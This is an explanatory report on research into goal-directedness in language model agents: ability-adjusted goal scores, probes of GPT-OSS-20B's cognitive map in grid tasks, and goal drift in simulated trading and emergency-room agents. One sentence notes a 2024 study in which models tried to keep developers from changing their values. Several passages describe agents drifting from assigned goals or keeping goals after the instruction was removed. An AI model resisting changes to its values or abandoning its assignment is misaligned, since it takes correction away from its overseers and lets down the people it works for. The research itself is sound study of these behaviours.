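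The weakness of this approach is that behaviour can mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. An agent may pursue a goal but fail because it lacks an ability, and an agent with a different goal may do what we want for as long as doing so serves that goal. Researchers have begun to address the first problem by measuring ability separately.

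### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has to reach a goal it has been given. Their measure is

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

Here R is the model's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random, and R* is what the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means that the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if the result is poor, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

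The hard part is finding R*. In the simplest task, a model has to stack two blocks from a small set to make the tallest possible tower. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement is typically off by about 10 percent. The model can measure as often as it likes, and averaging 16 measurements would cut the typical error to 2.5 percent. Everitt and colleagues estimate R* as follows:

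1. They ask the model only to find the height of one block, many times over, and record its errors.
2. They take the true heights of the blocks from the tower task and add errors drawn at random from that record.
3. They pick the two blocks that now look tallest and add up their true heights.
4. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Two blocks chosen at random from five have an average combined height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's errors on single blocks predict that its towers will average 17.3 cm, but they average only 16.6 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (16.6 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or about 0.7.

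| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower of two blocks | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, with a 20 percent chance of a random action and a 20 percent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia | The same, plus building |
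| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls on the first and last tasks may be due to chance. Every model measured each block less often when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, taller than any of the blocks could be.

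The score is distinct from ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers to order almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in mostly the same order on a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better on the first task when told to "really go for it", though still much worse than it could have.

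Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because the researchers found that longer contexts didn't cause the drop. A competing goal might explain them. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model that tends to finish quickly won't measure the same block 16 times. A model may also fail to work out how the parts of a task fit together, although this seemed rare in the logs. The eight models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies.

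All eight ran with frozen weights, and two of them scored very high on the task that involved planning, random setbacks and distractions. If pursuing a given goal counts as having one, these results contradict the conclusion of the amnesia argument.

### Beliefs and plans in a grid

An agent may walk into a wall because it is wrong about where the wall is. To check for such errors, Arghal and colleagues looked at the activations of GPT-OSS-20B while it moved through square grids towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and from open fields to mazes. The model saw the whole grid as text before every move, so it didn't have to remember anything.

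The model made fewer good moves on larger grids and in denser mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In these tests, it behaved like a system heading for the goal. But when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves went towards the key.

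Next, they trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the activations. A nonlinear probe, with one hidden layer, identified about 70 percent of the cells correctly. On grids where it got 76 percent, a linear probe got only 39 percent. The nonlinear probe placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two cells from their true positions. The researchers call the reconstructed grid a cognitive map.

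On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were the best available on this map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a wrong move on the real grid has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. The map explained the largest share of wrong moves in the more open grids, at up to 88 percent, and the smallest in the mazes, at 37 percent. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the map did, with about 87 percent accuracy on average. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the map's predictions,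 but it also made it easier for a move to count as right.

They also tried to read the next ten moves at once from the activations. The table shows how often their best probe got the opening moves right.

| Moves predicted correctly | Before the model reasons in writing | After it reasons | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The first five | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

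A trained probe can beat random guessing just by learning that a path across a grid often continues in the same direction for several steps. Still, the activations contain some information about later moves. After the model has reasoned, they contain more information about the next move and less about the fifth than before. The reasoning may have moved the longer plan into the text, where the model can reread it at every step.

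As with the rhymes at the line break, the probe may be finding information that the model doesn't use at that point. Arghal and colleagues applied the probe at the tokens that mark the end of the prompt and the beginning of the reply. Changing the activations at such tokens in one layer didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the move.

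### Goal drift in trading agents

The block and grid tests keep the goal and the current situation visible. In longer runs, an agent's record grows and may start to conflict with its assignment. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Technical Report* using a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. Each simulated quarter, the agent could buy and sell stocks, some of which suited that goal and others the opposite goal of maximising profit.

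In the first experiment, the agent received news and emails that argued for the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. The researchers compared the share of its budget that it invested in line with its goal with the share in a run without such pressure:

drift = share without pressure − share with pressure

If the share fell from 80 to 60 percent, the drift was 0.2. When the prompt only stated the goal, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was to maximise profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was to minimise emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to ignore the other.

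In the second, harder experiment, the agent first had to maximise profit as a means to its real goal, then return to reducing emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of maximising profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

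The assignment stayed in the context the whole time, unlike the rules that agents lose in compaction, so missing text didn't cause the drift. Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the assignment was the problem by replacing the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. The agents drifted much less, which suggests that distance matters little. In another test, they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its earlier replies with random strings. The more random strings there were, the higher the drift scores.

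Arike and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that agents drift because they continue the pattern of their earlier behaviour. The test shows that agents copy, but an agent that copies random strings can't place orders, so it gets a high score without moving towards profit. The conclusion fits the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, in which models made more errors after seeing errors in their own record.

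### Drift from another agent's record

If agents continue the pattern in their context, they might also continue a pattern that another agent started. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) tested this with newer models in the same simulation. When these models managed the fund themselves with the goal of maximising profit, they showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each newer model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted and manage the fund for another ten quarters.

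Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason in writing usually recognised the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. In a harder version, where GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

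Drift here depends on both the context and the weights. The same Qwen model stayed on course with its own record but drifted with GPT-4o mini's, while GPT-5.1 recovered from GPT-4o mini's record. However, all the takeovers under pressure started from a single GPT-4o mini run, and other runs might be easier or harder to recover from.

Some apparent drift may come from unclear instructions. In the harder version, many models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. GPT-5-mini made a similar mistake in the simpler takeover test when its prompt left out that the budget included stocks it already held. It recovered fully once this was added.

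Menon and colleagues also changed the goal partway through a run. The system prompt asked for maximum profit for 15 quarters, and then they rewrote it to ask for low emissions, leaving the rest of the record unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept maximising profit. A goal can therefore persist after the instruction is removed, because the record of pursuing it remains. These two models may have missed the change in the prompt, or given more weight to their earlier actions.

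A goal's position in the context also matters. When the system prompt asked for profit and the next user message asked for low emissions, both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. The Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly followed the user. Following the system prompt in this test didn't predict resistance to drift, since Qwen3-235B did fairly well on the test but inherited drift easily.

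The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the pressure was to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift in the version with pressure alone. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. An agent that drifts here may also be following values from its training, as many people would prefer.

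### Goals in the context and dispositions in the weights

A goal that comes from the context should disappear with it, but a disposition in the weights comes back in every new conversation because the weights stay the same.

| Change | Goal supplied by the context | Disposition in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all the text and notes, keep the weights | It disappears | It comes back |
| Keep the text, use another model | It usually continues | It disappears unless the new model shares it |

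GPT-OSS-20B's attraction to useless keys looks like a disposition in the weights. It appeared across many separate runs, even though the task didn't reward picking up these keys and the model had no memory of earlier runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. GPT-OSS 120B's habit of choosing "planet" in Hangman also recurred across separate runs. The trading agents drifted more when pressured towards lower emissions than when pressured towards profit. This may reflect a preference from training, but differences between the messages could also explain it.

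A disposition may be a habit rather than a goal. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions partly by whether they change when the outcome loses its value. We could tell GPT-OSS-20B that every key lowers its score, or put a wall between it and the key. If getting keys were a goal, we would expect the model to take detours around the wall and to stop pursuing keys that lowered its score. If it only had a habit, it might keep moving towards those keys. The model reached the real goal in 98.9 percent of the runs with a useless key, so its tendency to go for keys is weak in either case.

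Freezing the weights makes such dispositions more permanent. A user may talk a model out of one during a conversation, but the next conversation starts with the same weights. If a model did get a harmful goal from training, it also couldn't unlearn that goal from experience after deployment. Arike and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to keep developers from changing their values, although no prompt told them to. Neither drift study tested goals of that kind, and Everitt and colleagues also measured only goals they put in the prompt.

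### What an assessment should vary

An assessor first has to specify the system, including the version of the weights, the software, any saved files and any instructions the provider adds. Buckner notes that most companies give their chatbots a default prompt that users can't see. If a goal comes back after a reset, it may have come from that prompt or a forgotten file. The goal's return is good evidence of a disposition in the weights only if the prompt and files have been removed too.

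To find out how firmly the parcel agent pursues its errand, we can run it with and without its notes, and reset it at different points, such as before and after it finds the key. We can state the assignment in the system prompt, a user message or a file, and place it just before the next action or 100,000 tokens earlier. We can also delete the assignment but keep the record of the agent's actions, as in the test where Qwen3-235B kept maximising profit. Finally, we can give the agent the record of another agent that has started delivering parcels to the wrong room.

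Each of these changes may affect what the agent can do as well as what it tries to do. Suppose it delivers 90 parcels out of 100 with its notes and 40 without them. The drop alone doesn't show that the agent is less goal-directed, because losing the notes may have made it less able to deliver parcels. To check, we can test it without notes on the separate parts of the errand and use the results to predict the most it could deliver. If the prediction is 40 and acting at random delivers none, the agent is still using all the ability it has left, and its score on Everitt and colleagues' measure is 40 / 40 = 1. If the prediction is 80, its score is 40 / 80 = 0.5, and something other than missing information is keeping it from the goal.
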